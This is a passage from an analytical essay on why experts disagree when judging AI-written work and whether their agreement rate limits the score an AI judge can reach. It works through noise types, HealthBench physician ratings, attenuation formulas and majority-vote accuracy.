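Experts seem to find it at least as hard to agree about AI-written research. When the participants in *The Alien Space of Science* compared ten pairs of AI-written reports, two of them chose the same report only 58% of the time. If they favoured neither side and could not declare a tie, this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.16, close to the average for journal reviewers.

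Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, and some participants may have known little about the topics. But people who know the work well can disagree too. In a survey that accompanied the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, authors ranked their own submissions by scientific contribution. Co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed about which was better around a third of the time, though they presumably knew the papers better than any reviewer did.

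## Why experts disagree

Experts may disagree about the same piece of work because one is stricter, reacts more strongly to a particular feature, or is having a bad day. They may also fill in missing information differently, or hold different but defensible views of what good work is. An agreement rate combines all these causes, although they have different implications for a reference standard. A tired expert may well have made a mistake, but two experts with different priorities may both have judged well.

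### Strictness, particular cases and bad days

Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, the 2021 book they wrote with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, describe three kinds of noise, their word for unwanted variation in judgments of the same case. Their example is two judges who sentence the same ten offenders:

- Level noise is a difference in general severity, so one judge's sentences are longer on average.
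- Pattern noise is a difference in how the judges respond to particular cases. The harsher judge may go easy on some offences, and the milder one may be severe with repeat offenders, so they would rank the ten offenders differently.
- Occasion noise is variation in one judge's own decisions from day to day, perhaps because she is tired or in a hurry.

The effect can be large. In one study, the average sentence was seven years, and the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years.

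The same three kinds of noise can affect the specialists who read reports on Japan's elderly consumers. One specialist may score every report lower than her colleague does. She may particularly dislike forecasts that rest on uncertain assumptions. And on a Friday afternoon she may miss a flaw she would have noticed on Monday. Her strictness matters when she decides whether a single report is good enough, but not when she compares two.

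*Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article on the book's lessons for cancer specialists, gives the relation between these quantities:

system noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Each term is a standard deviation, and occasion noise counts as part of pattern noise. In the earlier example of editors scoring reports out of ten, differences in generosity contributed a variance of 0.25, and everything else except the reports' quality contributed 0.75. Level noise is therefore 0.5 points, pattern noise about 0.87 points and system noise 1 point. According to Sibony and Sunstein, pattern noise is often the largest of the three kinds. It is also hard to reduce, because it reflects people's values and tastes.

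### Missing information

The two specialists in the Japan case may disagree because nobody told them who the report was for. One who imagines a government planner will want an estimate of total demand, while one who imagines a retailer will want a description of the different customer groups. They might agree if they both knew who the reader was.

*Contextualized Evaluations (2024)* tested this idea on vague requests to language models. The researchers gave evaluators context for each request, written as follow-up questions and the answers a user might give. They found that this context can make evaluators agree more often and can substantially change how often each model wins.

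Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement in two large collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. In one example, a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described what such a server does, and the other behaved like one and waited for a command. Both were reasonable readings of the request. Unclear requests played a part in 20% of the disagreements in one collection and 22% in the other. Length played a part in 38% and 44%, and errors in 14% and 24%. These percentages can overlap because one disagreement can have several causes.

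Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreements came from individual preferences rather than mistakes. This is plausible for everyday requests, but the researchers inferred the causes by reading the answers afterwards. They could easily see that two answers differed in length, for example, without knowing whether that influenced anyone. Most of the requests also came from real chatbot users, so the share of disagreements due to each cause may be different when experts judge professional work.

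### Different but defensible standards

Experts who have the same information may still want different things from the work. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. The psychiatrists used a shared eight-factor rubric, but the reliability of their ratings was only 0.09 to 0.30. They disagreed most about responses on suicide and self-harm.

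In interviews, some of the psychiatrists put safety first, others prioritized keeping the person engaged, and others paid particular attention to culture. A response that immediately directs a suicidal person to a crisis line might satisfy the first group but seem dismissive to the second. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement reflects coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies and that better measurement would not resolve it.

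The interviews support this conclusion more than the ratings do. Some psychiatrists consistently gave lower ratings than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, and a difference in strictness can produce very low agreement by itself. Suppose one psychiatrist gives half the responses a 4 and the other half a 5, while a colleague gives the same two halves a 2 and a 3. They rank the responses identically, but Krippendorff's alpha is −0.6. So the alpha of −0.20 on one of the factors, which the researchers interpret as structured disagreement, does not establish that the psychiatrists preferred different responses. The gap in strictness could come from a difference in clinical philosophy, but the ratings alone can't establish that. Each psychiatrist also rated each response only once, so we don't know how much of the disagreement would have remained if they had rated the responses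 again.

### One agreement rate, two situations

Suppose specialists in consumer markets compare 100 pairs of research reports, and two specialists chosen at random agree on 68 of the pairs. At least two very different situations could produce this level of agreement.

Suppose specialists compare pairs of reports, and one report in every pair really is better. Each specialist picks the better report 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Two specialists will then agree on 68% of pairs, because both are right on 64% (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong on 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

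In the second case, nobody makes a mistake. Every pair contains one report built around a forecast and one around groups of consumers. Eighty percent of the specialists belong to a school that always prefers the forecast, and 20% to a school that always prefers the other report. Two specialists drawn at random both belong to the larger school 64% of the time and both to the smaller one 4% of the time, so they again agree 68% of the time.

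Researchers can ask the same specialists to judge the same pairs again to find out whether they disagree because they make random mistakes or because they belong to two different schools. If the mistakes are fresh each time, a specialist will agree with her own earlier verdicts on only 68% of pairs, for the same reason that she agrees with a colleague on 68%. If the specialists belong to two schools, each will repeat all of her earlier verdicts.

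| | Independent mistakes | Two schools |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two specialists drawn at random | 68% | 68% |
| A specialist's agreement with her own earlier verdicts | 68% | 100% |
| Agreement between any two named specialists | About 68% | 100% or 0% |

The last row offers a second test, which does not require anyone to judge the work twice. If the specialists all judge the same pairs, researchers can check whether some specialists always side with one another. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) develops a statistical version of this test, in which people decide whether one another's labels are valid. People are probably applying a common standard and finding some items hard if the results depend mostly on the item, but they probably have different standards if the results depend mostly on who is judging whom.

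Real groups of experts probably disagree both because schools of thought differ and because individual experts are inconsistent. Suppose the two schools exist, but each specialist follows her own school's preference only 90% of the time. If she judged the same pairs again, she would repeat 82% of her verdicts, and she would agree with a randomly chosen colleague on about 62%. Inconsistency alone would produce disagreement on 18% of pairs, and the difference between the schools adds about 20 percentage points.

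### What a second verdict can and cannot show

Researchers who ask experts to judge the same work twice often find that many of the judgments change. In *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025) describe a survey in which Rutkow and colleagues asked surgeons about the same test cases at different times. In 12 of the 19 cases, the surgeons reversed at least a fifth of their responses.

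At the midpoints of the published ranges, surgeons reversed their own opinions about 23% of the time. Two different surgeons would have disagreed about 32% of the time, if the reported agreement is the share of surgeons who gave the more common answer. These reversals could therefore account for roughly 70% of the disagreement between surgeons. Some of them may have been sensible changes of mind, however, since medical practice can change between surveys.

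Experts seem to contradict their own earlier judgments most often in borderline cases. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites earlier research in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had already diagnosed. They reached the same diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers, but for only 53% of samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer).

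An expert's verdict can change because their standard has shifted, rather than through a random slip. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied how one expert reader divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels. Months later, the reader divided the myths in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The two sequences of labels were much the same but started one step apart, which looks more like a shift in interpretation than carelessness. The study covers only one reader and three texts.

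The two-situations example leaves out consistent mistakes. A specialist who misunderstands how a forecast works can give the same wrong answer every time, like the thermometer that always reads two degrees too high.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) also notes that people may interpret the same criterion differently. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so a repeat test will not reveal the difference. To detect it, researchers have to ask people how they understood the criterion or analyse their answers to several related questions.

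Low self-agreement is also ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues review decades of research showing that people often answer survey questions even when they have no settled opinion. An expert forced to choose between two reports they find equally good may pick the first today and the second next month, without being wrong either time. Letting experts declare a tie would separate some of these cases from real errors.

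Unstable answers can still affect the reference. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. Removing the same number of annotators at random would also have changed some majorities, so inconsistency may not explain all of these changes.

### Physicians' disagreement in HealthBench

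*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest attempt to divide expert disagreement into its sources. It uses data from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well AI models answer health questions. Physicians read a conversation and an AI response, then decided whether the response met a particular criterion. The paper analyses 60,896 of these judgments, made by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a response and a criterion. Nearly all the cases had exactly two judgments, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

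Borgohain and Mariathas estimated that the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variation in judgments and the criterion for 15.8%. They describe the remaining 81.8% as a combination of pattern noise and occasion noise, and conclude that the limit on physicians' agreement is largely structural.

The 81.8% remainder is too high as a measure of noise, because the model has no term for the case. Some AI responses clearly meet a criterion and others clearly fail it, so judgments vary from case to case even when every physician agrees. The remainder includes this variation.

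Disagreement between physicians accounts for an estimated 62% of the variation in their judgments, based on the published figures. Physicians decided that the criterion was met in 77% of judgments, so two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ about 35% of the time (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Two judgments of the same case differed about 22% of the time, and 22/35 is about 62%. The other 38% of the variation comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree, and the criterion accounts for part of that 38%.

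| Source of variation | Share of total |
|---|---|
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Other agreed differences between cases | About 22% |
| Physicians' general strictness | 2.4% |
| Other disagreement between physicians | About 60% |

So about a quarter of the 81.8% is not noise, though the exact split is uncertain. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applied each criterion, that term accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Some physicians may therefore have consistently read a criterion more strictly than their colleagues. If so, the agreed differences between responses would be larger and the unexplained disagreement smaller.

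Their main finding about strictness still holds after this correction. Differences in strictness account for only about 4% of the disagreement (2.4 out of 62), so choosing stricter or more lenient physicians would have little effect on how often they agree. When the researchers removed the votes of the seven most unusual physicians, disagreement fell by just 0.06 percentage points. Strictness mattered much more in the psychiatrists' ratings, perhaps because a five-point scale leaves more room for generosity than a yes-or-no question about a specific criterion.

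The other 60% could come from stable differences in how physicians react to particular responses, or from individual physicians wavering in their judgments. No physician judged the same case twice, so the data can't separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that wavering might make up 20% to 40% of their remainder, based on the pathologists' results for atypia, but diagnosing a biopsy is a very different task from judging a response.

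### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For part of the dataset, a separate group of physicians recorded whether each conversation contained uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty, so the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high. When the only uncertainty was a real gap in medical knowledge, they disagreed on 13.4% of cases, almost the same as with no uncertainty.

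If physicians had disagreed as rarely on cases with missing context as on other cases, the share of cases with disagreement in this part of the data would have fallen from about 19% to 13%, a drop of around three in ten. Borgohain and Mariathas call the effect of missing context modest because it explains only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. That measure understates the effect. Two physicians either agree or disagree on a case, so even a perfect estimate of the chance of disagreement would leave much of the outcome unexplained.

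Supplying the context is less certain to have this effect. Physicians probably judged responses to vague questions by different criteria, such as whether the AI had asked for the right information. Disagreement was highest, at 30%, on the group of criteria about seeking context, so these criteria may have been harder to apply. A better test would have physicians judge the same responses with and without the context, as evaluators did in *Contextualized Evaluations*.

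The result for medical uncertainty is also limited to the criteria physicians were applying. Uncertainty did not make these criteria harder to apply, but physicians might still disagree about which of two treatment plans is better. For example, two physicians who disagree about the best treatment for a poorly understood condition may agree that an AI response should admit the uncertainty. If they grade only whether the response did so, they will give the same verdict.

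### Disagreement as information

Some researchers argue that disagreement is useful evidence about the work and that forcing people to agree destroys that evidence. In *Truth Is a Lie*, Aroyo and Welty (2015) asked many online workers to identify the relation between medical terms in a sentence. When a sentence stated that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, the workers all chose "treats". Another sentence mentioned that DDT controlled the insects that spread typhus when antibiotics were in short supply. That sentence only implies that antibiotics treat typhus, and the workers disagreed about the relation, so their disagreement correctly showed which sentence was less clear.

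Aroyo and Welty also found that detailed guidelines can raise agreement without improving the labels, because annotators have to make choices they may not believe in. They also claim that, outside mathematics, truth is "entirely relative" and closely related to consensus. One of their own examples is hard to reconcile with this claim. Medical experts labelled a sentence as stating that haemophilia causes a certain joint disease, because they knew this to be true, but the sentence said only that a physician had identified a relationship between the two. Non-experts read it more literally and did not make this mistake. Calling the experts' label a mistake assumes that the sentence's meaning does not depend on how many experts agree about it.

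Plank (2022) makes the argument more carefully in *The “Problem” of Human Label Variation*. She defines human label variation as plausible variation, which can arise because an item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain or several answers are correct. She avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the different views can't all hold. She treats errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention, as a separate category and calls telling the two apart an open challenge.

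Plank's view conflicts with the idea of noise over lasting differences in values. In their example, Sibony and Sunstein assume that two judges should give the same sentence, because an offender's punishment should not depend on who hears the case. A lasting difference in the judges' values is then unwanted. On Plank's view, the same kind of difference between two readers may be worth recording. Neither view is right for all work, since two engineers should agree on whether a program deletes a customer's data but two editors can reasonably prefer different stories.

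*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, argues that treating disagreement as noise erases the experience of people outside the majority, and that researchers should map the range of views instead of looking for one right answer. The argument is stronger for questions such as whether a remark is offensive or a street feels unsafe than for whether a calculation is correct, because with the first kind of question researchers are partly trying to learn about the experience of the person judging.

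*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) shows that some disagreement between annotators comes from mistakes. Four annotators, mostly master's students in computational linguistics, read 500 pairs of sentences, decided whether the first supported the second, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they reviewed all the labels and reasons without being told who had written them, and rejected 11% of their own. Removing the rejected labels raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50.

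In one pair of sentences, the first stated that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator judged that the first sentence supported the second, but all four annotators, including that one, later rejected this label. Another labeled the pair a contradiction and later withdrew the label because the lowest price doesn't determine the highest, but two of the others found the reasoning for the contradiction acceptable. So even in a simple case, people may disagree about whether a label was an error.

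The rise in agreement may partly reflect persuasion, because the annotators saw one another's reasons before they reconsidered their own. But even after they withdrew their errors, the sentence pairs still had 1.5 different labels on average. Both sides are therefore right about part of the data, since some of the original disagreement came from errors and some remained after the annotators had reconsidered.

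How researchers define an error also affects which source of disagreement looks most important. When Chew and colleagues reanalysed the same labels and counted every departure from the consensus as an error, the errors depended more on the sentence pair than on the annotator. The errors depended almost entirely on the annotator when the researchers counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected.

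### Why expert judgment is hard to learn

If an expert's standard is stable and she can describe it, a model given that description should predict her verdicts better. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. The study tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, give the same scores as each expert. Even with the best of four methods, the model exactly matched between 23% and 46% of an expert's scores.

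The experts' explanations of their criteria did not improve the predictions much. The researchers used model editing, which changes a small part of a model's stored knowledge. They compared edits that included only an expert's background with edits that also included her stated criteria. Adding the criteria made the predictions worse for seven experts, better for one and no different for one.

Lin and colleagues suggest that expert judgment is partly tacit, meaning experts use knowledge they can't fully put into words. That may be true, but there are other explanations. The experts described their criteria after scoring the proposals, so their descriptions may have been rationalisations. The editing technique was also designed to change facts in a model, and a small model may not be able to apply a complicated standard even if the expert has described it well.

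The results for separate qualities are similarly hard to interpret. The edited models matched 36% of the experts' scores for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the outside knowledge and personal values that judging innovativeness requires. But random guessing would match more than 4% of scores on any scale of up to 20 points. The models probably gave scores that the experts seldom used, which would mean they were too strict or too lenient rather than lacking tacit knowledge.

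The experts' inconsistency may have made them harder to imitate. When they rescored some of the proposals about three months later, 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, 25% fell and 37.5% rose. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores they compared, and because the percentages are exact eighths, it could be as few as eight. Every changed score moved by only one point, so the experts may still have ranked the proposals in much the same order.

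## Whether expert agreement sets an upper limit on a judge's score

If two experts pick the same research report in only 68% of pairs, it may seem that nobody scored against those experts could do better than 68%. The argument goes like this:

1. The experts' verdict is the reference standard, so a judge's score is the share of cases on which she matches an expert.
2. No judge can match an expert more often than another expert does.
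3. The rate at which experts agree is therefore the highest score any judge can reach.

Premise 1 only describes how the scoring works. Premise 2 is false because the second expert also makes mistakes, and a judge who makes fewer of them will match the first expert more often. The premise sounds plausible because a second expert seems to be the best judge available.

Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the source of the idea of a limit. They quote six papers on language technology that assert it, some by leading researchers. None of the six cites a source, and a professional literature search service couldn't find one. Two of them make a more careful claim. For example, Resnik and Lin describe human agreement as the limit on "our ability to measure automated performance". This is closer to the truth, because an unreliable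 reference limits what a score can show but not how good a judge can be.

### Why a judge can score above expert agreement

In the earlier example of independent mistakes, each expert picks the better report 80% of the time, and two experts agree on 68% of pairs. A judge who always picks the better report matches an expert whenever that expert is right, so she scores 80%. Her score is higher than 68% because she and an expert differ only when the expert is wrong, while two experts can differ when either is wrong.

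More generally, suppose experts have accuracy p and a judge has accuracy q, and all their mistakes are independent. Then:

agreement between two experts = p² + (1 − p)²

judge's score against one expert = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q

In the second formula, pq is the share of pairs on which the judge and the expert are both right. The other product is the share on which both are wrong. Those pairs also count as matches because the judge and the expert pick the same inferior report. With p = 0.8, the score is 0.2 + 0.6q.

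| Judge's accuracy | Score against one expert |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 70% | 62% |
| 80% (same as the experts) | 68% |
| 90% | 74% |
| 100% | 80% |

A judge who is 90% accurate therefore scores 6 percentage points above the experts' agreement with each other. Any judge more accurate than the experts will score above their agreement, as long as the experts do better than guessing.

Researchers usually know how often experts agree but not how often they are right. Under the same assumptions, they can work backwards from the agreement rate A:

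p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Because a perfect judge scores p, this is also the maximum score.

| Agreement between experts | Maximum score against one expert |
|---|---|
| 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 72% |
| 68% | 80% |
| 71.4% (the research reports judged for Lv and colleagues) | 83% |
| 80% | 89% |
| 90% | 95% |

The highest agreement rate a judge can reach with an expert is never more than 12.5 percentage points above the experts' agreement rate with one another. If chance agreement is 50%, the highest kappa a judge can reach with an expert is the square root of the experts' kappa with one another. For example, if the experts' kappa is 0.36, the judge's kappa can be at most 0.6.

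*TripScore* (2025), a benchmark for AI-written travel plans, applied this reasoning to open-ended work. Each of 1,468 pairs of plans went to three travel specialists, who could choose either plan or reject both. On average, two specialists agreed 71.7% of the time. If there are K possible verdicts and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the agreement formula becomes p² + (1 − p)²/(K − 1), and the observed agreement implies that each specialist is about 84% accurate. The benchmark's automatic scorer matched the specialists on 60.3% of pairs, which the researchers convert to an accuracy of about 69%.

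### Easy cases, hard cases and rival standards

These formulas treat every pair as equally difficult, which is seldom true. In the earlier set of 100 pairs, 36 had a plainly bad report and the other 64 were toss-ups. The editors agreed on 68 of the 100. A judge who spots every bad report will match an editor on those 36 pairs and on about 32 of the toss-ups, whatever she picks. Her maximum score is 68%, so in this case it does equal the experts' agreement.

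Most sets of work fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose a share m of experts, at least half, prefer the more popular report in a pair. A judge who picks that report matches a randomly chosen expert with probability m, while two experts agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². The judge's probability is higher by (2m − 1)(1 − m), which is zero only if the experts are evenly split or unanimous. If experts agree 68% of the time, the judge's highest possible score can therefore be anywhere from 68% to 80%, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs.

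A few verdicts per case are not enough to settle where in that range a judge's maximum score lies. In a two-way choice, how often three experts are unanimous follows arithmetically from how often pairs of them agree, so a third expert adds no information about the maximum. *TripScore* checked its 84% by predicting that all three specialists would agree in 59.4% of cases, and they agreed in 59.0%. This match is weaker support than it looks, because a different assumption also fits the data. If the better plan were obvious in about 43% of cases and the rest were toss-ups, all three would agree in 57.5%, which is also within the margin of error, but the maximum score would be only about 72%.

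The same reasoning applies when experts disagree because they hold different legitimate standards. In the example with two schools of specialists, 80% prefer the forecast. A judge who doesn't know which specialist will supply the reference can do no better than always picking the forecast, so her maximum score is the majority's share, 80%. A judge who consistently applies the smaller school's standard will score 20%, although her verdicts are just as defensible.

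### Scores on a scale

For ratings on a scale, the corresponding rule comes from test theory. It applies when the errors in the experts' ratings are unrelated to the judge's scores:

observed correlation = correlation with the true scores × √reliability

A perfect judge has a correlation of 1 with the true scores, so its correlation with the experts' ratings equals the square root of their reliability. The correlation between two experts with equally reliable ratings equals the reliability itself, which is lower because both sets of ratings contain errors.

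Journal reviewers had an average reliability of 0.34. Two reviewers' scores for the same papers would therefore have a correlation of about 0.34, but a judge who knew each paper's true score could reach a correlation of 0.58 with one reviewer. If researchers took 0.34 as the upper limit for a judge's correlation with one reviewer, they might stop improving a judge whose correlation with the true scores was still only 0.58.

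The correction for attenuation estimates a judge's correlation with the true scores by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a study of software that predicts how safe people find a street, a single human rating had a reliability of only 0.138. The maximum correlation with one rating was the square root of that, about 0.37. The software reached about 0.125, which the correction raises to 0.34. Unreliable ratings explain much of the low score, but the software was also a weak predictor.

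Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, derive the maximum from the spread of individual votes on the quality of audio and video files:

maximum correlation = √(V / (V + v/n))

V is the variance in true quality between files, v is the average variance of votes on the same file, and n is the number of votes per file. If both variances are 1, the limit is 0.71 with one vote and 0.89 with four. The limit therefore depends on how many people vote on each file and how much they disagree.

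True quality can't be observed, but researchers can test one consequence of the theory. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows that the square of the maximum should equal the correlation between two independent panels' average ratings. Cumlin tested this on four collections of speech, film and music ratings by randomly splitting each item's ratings into two halves. The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.80 for one speech collection and both 0.28 for another, where a perfect predictor could still reach 0.53. They were also close for the other two collections.

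These tests support the arithmetic, but they don't show that the average rating is correct. Pieper and Voran assume that the average of enough votes converges on the true quality, and Cumlin's perfect predictor exactly predicts the average rating these raters would give.

Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, shows how much a judge's agreement with humans depends on who the raters are. The study scored one AI judge against both groups of raters from *SummEval*, the collection of news summaries. Averaged over four qualities, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowd workers'. Unreliable ratings can't explain the 0.04, because the crowd panel's average was reliable enough to allow a correlation of about 0.9. Correcting for attenuation would barely change the result, and researchers would still have to decide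 whose ratings should count.

### Judges that exceed human agreement

Boguslav and Cohen used a search service to examine around 100 papers for counterexamples to the supposed limit. Six of the papers reported a total of 20 systems that scored higher than the agreement between the people who had labelled the data. The median human agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median score was 0.84. In one of these studies, a program detected deception in real trials better than people, who did only slightly better than chance.

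The search looked for counterexamples, so it doesn't show how common they are. Most of the papers also measured the systems by F1, which combines the share of a system's findings that are right with the share of all the right findings that it makes. F1 approximates kappa only when chance agreement is close to zero. The most convincing case is a competition to extract timelines from clinical notes, in which a few systems' scores exceeded even the agreement between the annotators and the adjudicator who settled the final labels.

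Human agreement still predicted how well systems did, with a rank correlation of 0.51 across all the systems Boguslav and Cohen collected, including those that fell short of human agreement. This makes sense, because tasks on which people are more accurate tend to have both higher agreement and higher maximum scores.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* to find out when a program can agree with human annotators more than they agree with each other. In the simplest one, two annotators sorted items into two classes. Each item had a fixed probability of going into the first class, the same for both annotators, who chose independently. A program learned from 1,000 labels, half from each annotator, and then all three labelled 100 new items. Over 100 runs, the average kappa was 0.16 between the two annotators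 and about 0.35 between the program and each annotator.

The program did better because it always chose the more likely label, while the annotators sometimes chose the less likely one. Making the annotators differ in how readily they used the first class increased the program's advantage, because the program learned a threshold between theirs. Similarly, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg found in 1970 that a simple model trained to imitate experts' predictions could predict outcomes better than the experts did.

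Richie and colleagues then tried 54 combinations of conditions, and the program fell short of human agreement in eight. In all eight, the annotators used information that the program didn't have, and in seven the program's choices also had a random element. An assisted non-expert who can't tell whether a market forecast is sound may likewise score below the experts' agreement, however consistent she is. But the simulations suggest that she could still exceed it if the gap in her knowledge is small.

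Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a test of whether a model is more accurate than the people who labelled its data. They assume that one annotator being right never makes another less likely to be right. The annotators' average accuracy then can't exceed the square root of their average agreement, counting each annotator's perfect agreement with herself. The researchers also assume that when the majority is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to repeat the same mistake, which makes the model's agreement with the majority a lower limit on its accuracy. On a task of deciding whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, the annotators' average accuracy was at most 90.4%, and the best model matched the majority on 91.9% of the items.

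The second assumption is doubtful for a model trained on labels from similar people, because the model may have learned the mistakes they share. The researchers could check this assumption only on simple picture puzzles with known answers, and they recommend collecting some correct labels for any real task.

### Fair comparisons with human agreement

Many reports that an AI judge has exceeded human agreement compare two different quantities. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a test of judgments about scientific figures, two human raters were within one point of each other 71.5% of the time, and an AI system was within one point of the raters' average 93.4% of the time. The researchers warn that these percentages measure different things. An average is easier to match because it cancels some of the individual raters' errors.

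*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) makes the comparison less cautiously. Its 16 experts had an average rank correlation of only 0.158 with one another, and the AI judge had a much higher correlation with their average. But a typical expert would also correlate better with an average than with another expert, at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15, by the Spearman-Brown formula and the attenuation rule. A judge should have to beat that figure to do better than a typical expert on this measure, and a perfect judge could reach about 0.87 with the average of all 16.

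He and colleagues made a fairer comparison by leaving out one human rater at a time and scoring that rater against the rest of the panel. One task was to rate how well programmers' notes explained the reasons for a code change. On the notes that divided the raters most, GPT-4 had an alpha of 0.63 with the panel's median rating, compared with 0.40 among the raters. But the left-out raters reached 0.57 with the median of the others, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been due to chance. Across all the notes, code summaries and code samples in the study, the best AI judges from earlier research scored below the left-out raters on all nine measures, although some gaps were small.

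Looking only at contested cases can also make a judge falsely appear to beat human agreement. When He and colleagues selected code summaries on which two raters disagreed and treated the third rater as the judge, the third rater also appeared to beat human agreement by a wide margin. Selecting for disagreement had lowered the two raters' agreement.

Expert agreement still doesn't set an upper limit on a judge's score, because the arithmetic shows that a sufficiently accurate judge can exceed it. But these results show that researchers need to score the experts and the judge against the same kind of reference before concluding that the judge is better.

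### What the maximum score still rules out

Once a judge reaches the maximum score, her score can't reflect any further improvement in her accuracy. Even below the maximum, the score understates improvements. If the experts are 80% accurate, a method that raises a judge's accuracy from 90% to 100% raises her score only from 74% to 80%.

If most of the reference labels are correct, the limit may have little practical effect. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of software that detects when a caller has finished speaking, estimates that 97.1% of its labels are right. A score well above that would mean the software was reproducing labelling mistakes, but the best model scored 86.1%, about 11 points below the limit. The 97.1% estimate is uncertain because it comes from one person's check of 197 clips, and three of that person's verdicts were wrong.

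A judge may score above the maximum by chance. On 100 pairs with a maximum of 80%, a perfect judge could easily score anywhere from 72% to 88%. A judge may also score above the maximum by learning the habits of the particular expert who supplies the reference. In the example with two schools, a judge who knows that the expert belongs to the smaller school can score 100%.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), a study of software that recognises emotions, sensibly treats a model score clearly above the estimated maximum as a warning that the estimate is too low, that test labels have leaked into the training data, or that the researchers calculated the two figures differently. The study also uses separate groups of annotators to estimate the maximum and to score the model, so that the same labelling errors don't affect both.

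Some estimates of the maximum repeat the original mistake of basing it on how well individual people score. Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, simulated the scores people would get on 343 web pages labelled for how controversial they were. The best published program did about as well as the simulated people, so Foley concludes that researchers should distrust further improvements unless they collect more labels. But most of these simulations modelled an ordinary annotator, who sometimes gives an unusual label, and a program that always gave the most common label could do better. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) similarly estimates its upper limit from how closely individuals match the group average, and acknowledges that a model may exceed it.

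### Single cases and averages

Researchers can still find out which of two methods is better when there is a limit on how often a judge can match an expert. Suppose non-experts are 85% accurate with one method of assistance and 75% accurate with another. They score 71% and 65% when graded against an expert who is right 80% of the time. The expert's mistakes shrink the difference from 10 points to 6, but the better method still scores higher.

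The main drawback of using this expert as the reference is that the researchers need more cases. If each method is tested on a separate set of pairs and the difference between methods is exactly as expected, they would need about 120 pairs per method with a perfect reference for the 95% confidence interval to exclude zero, and about 460 with this expert. Neither number depends on knowing which of the expert's verdicts are wrong.

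Search engine researchers have relied on this for decades. Their test collections contain queries, documents and human judgments of which documents are relevant, and people often disagree about relevance. Voorhees (2000), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, ranked search systems using different sets of judgments. The judgments differed substantially, but the rankings were very similar. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (2025) ran a similar test on newer systems and again found the rankings stable overall, although some models did worse under the new judgments.

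The same approach can work for research reports if the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the methods under comparison, but more cases won't help if the mistakes favour one method. If the expert overrates forecasts, and one AI assistant steers non-experts towards reports with forecasts, that assistant will have an unfair advantage whether the researchers use 100 pairs or 10,000.

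## Expert panels and pairwise preferences as a reference standard

To avoid depending on one expert, researchers can ask several to judge each piece of work and then pool the verdicts. Pooling cancels many of the mistakes that experts make separately, but not the tastes they share, such as a preference for reports with forecasts.

### Majority votes and averages

Suppose three specialists judge every pair of reports, each picks the better report 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is right when all three are right or when exactly two are:

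0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

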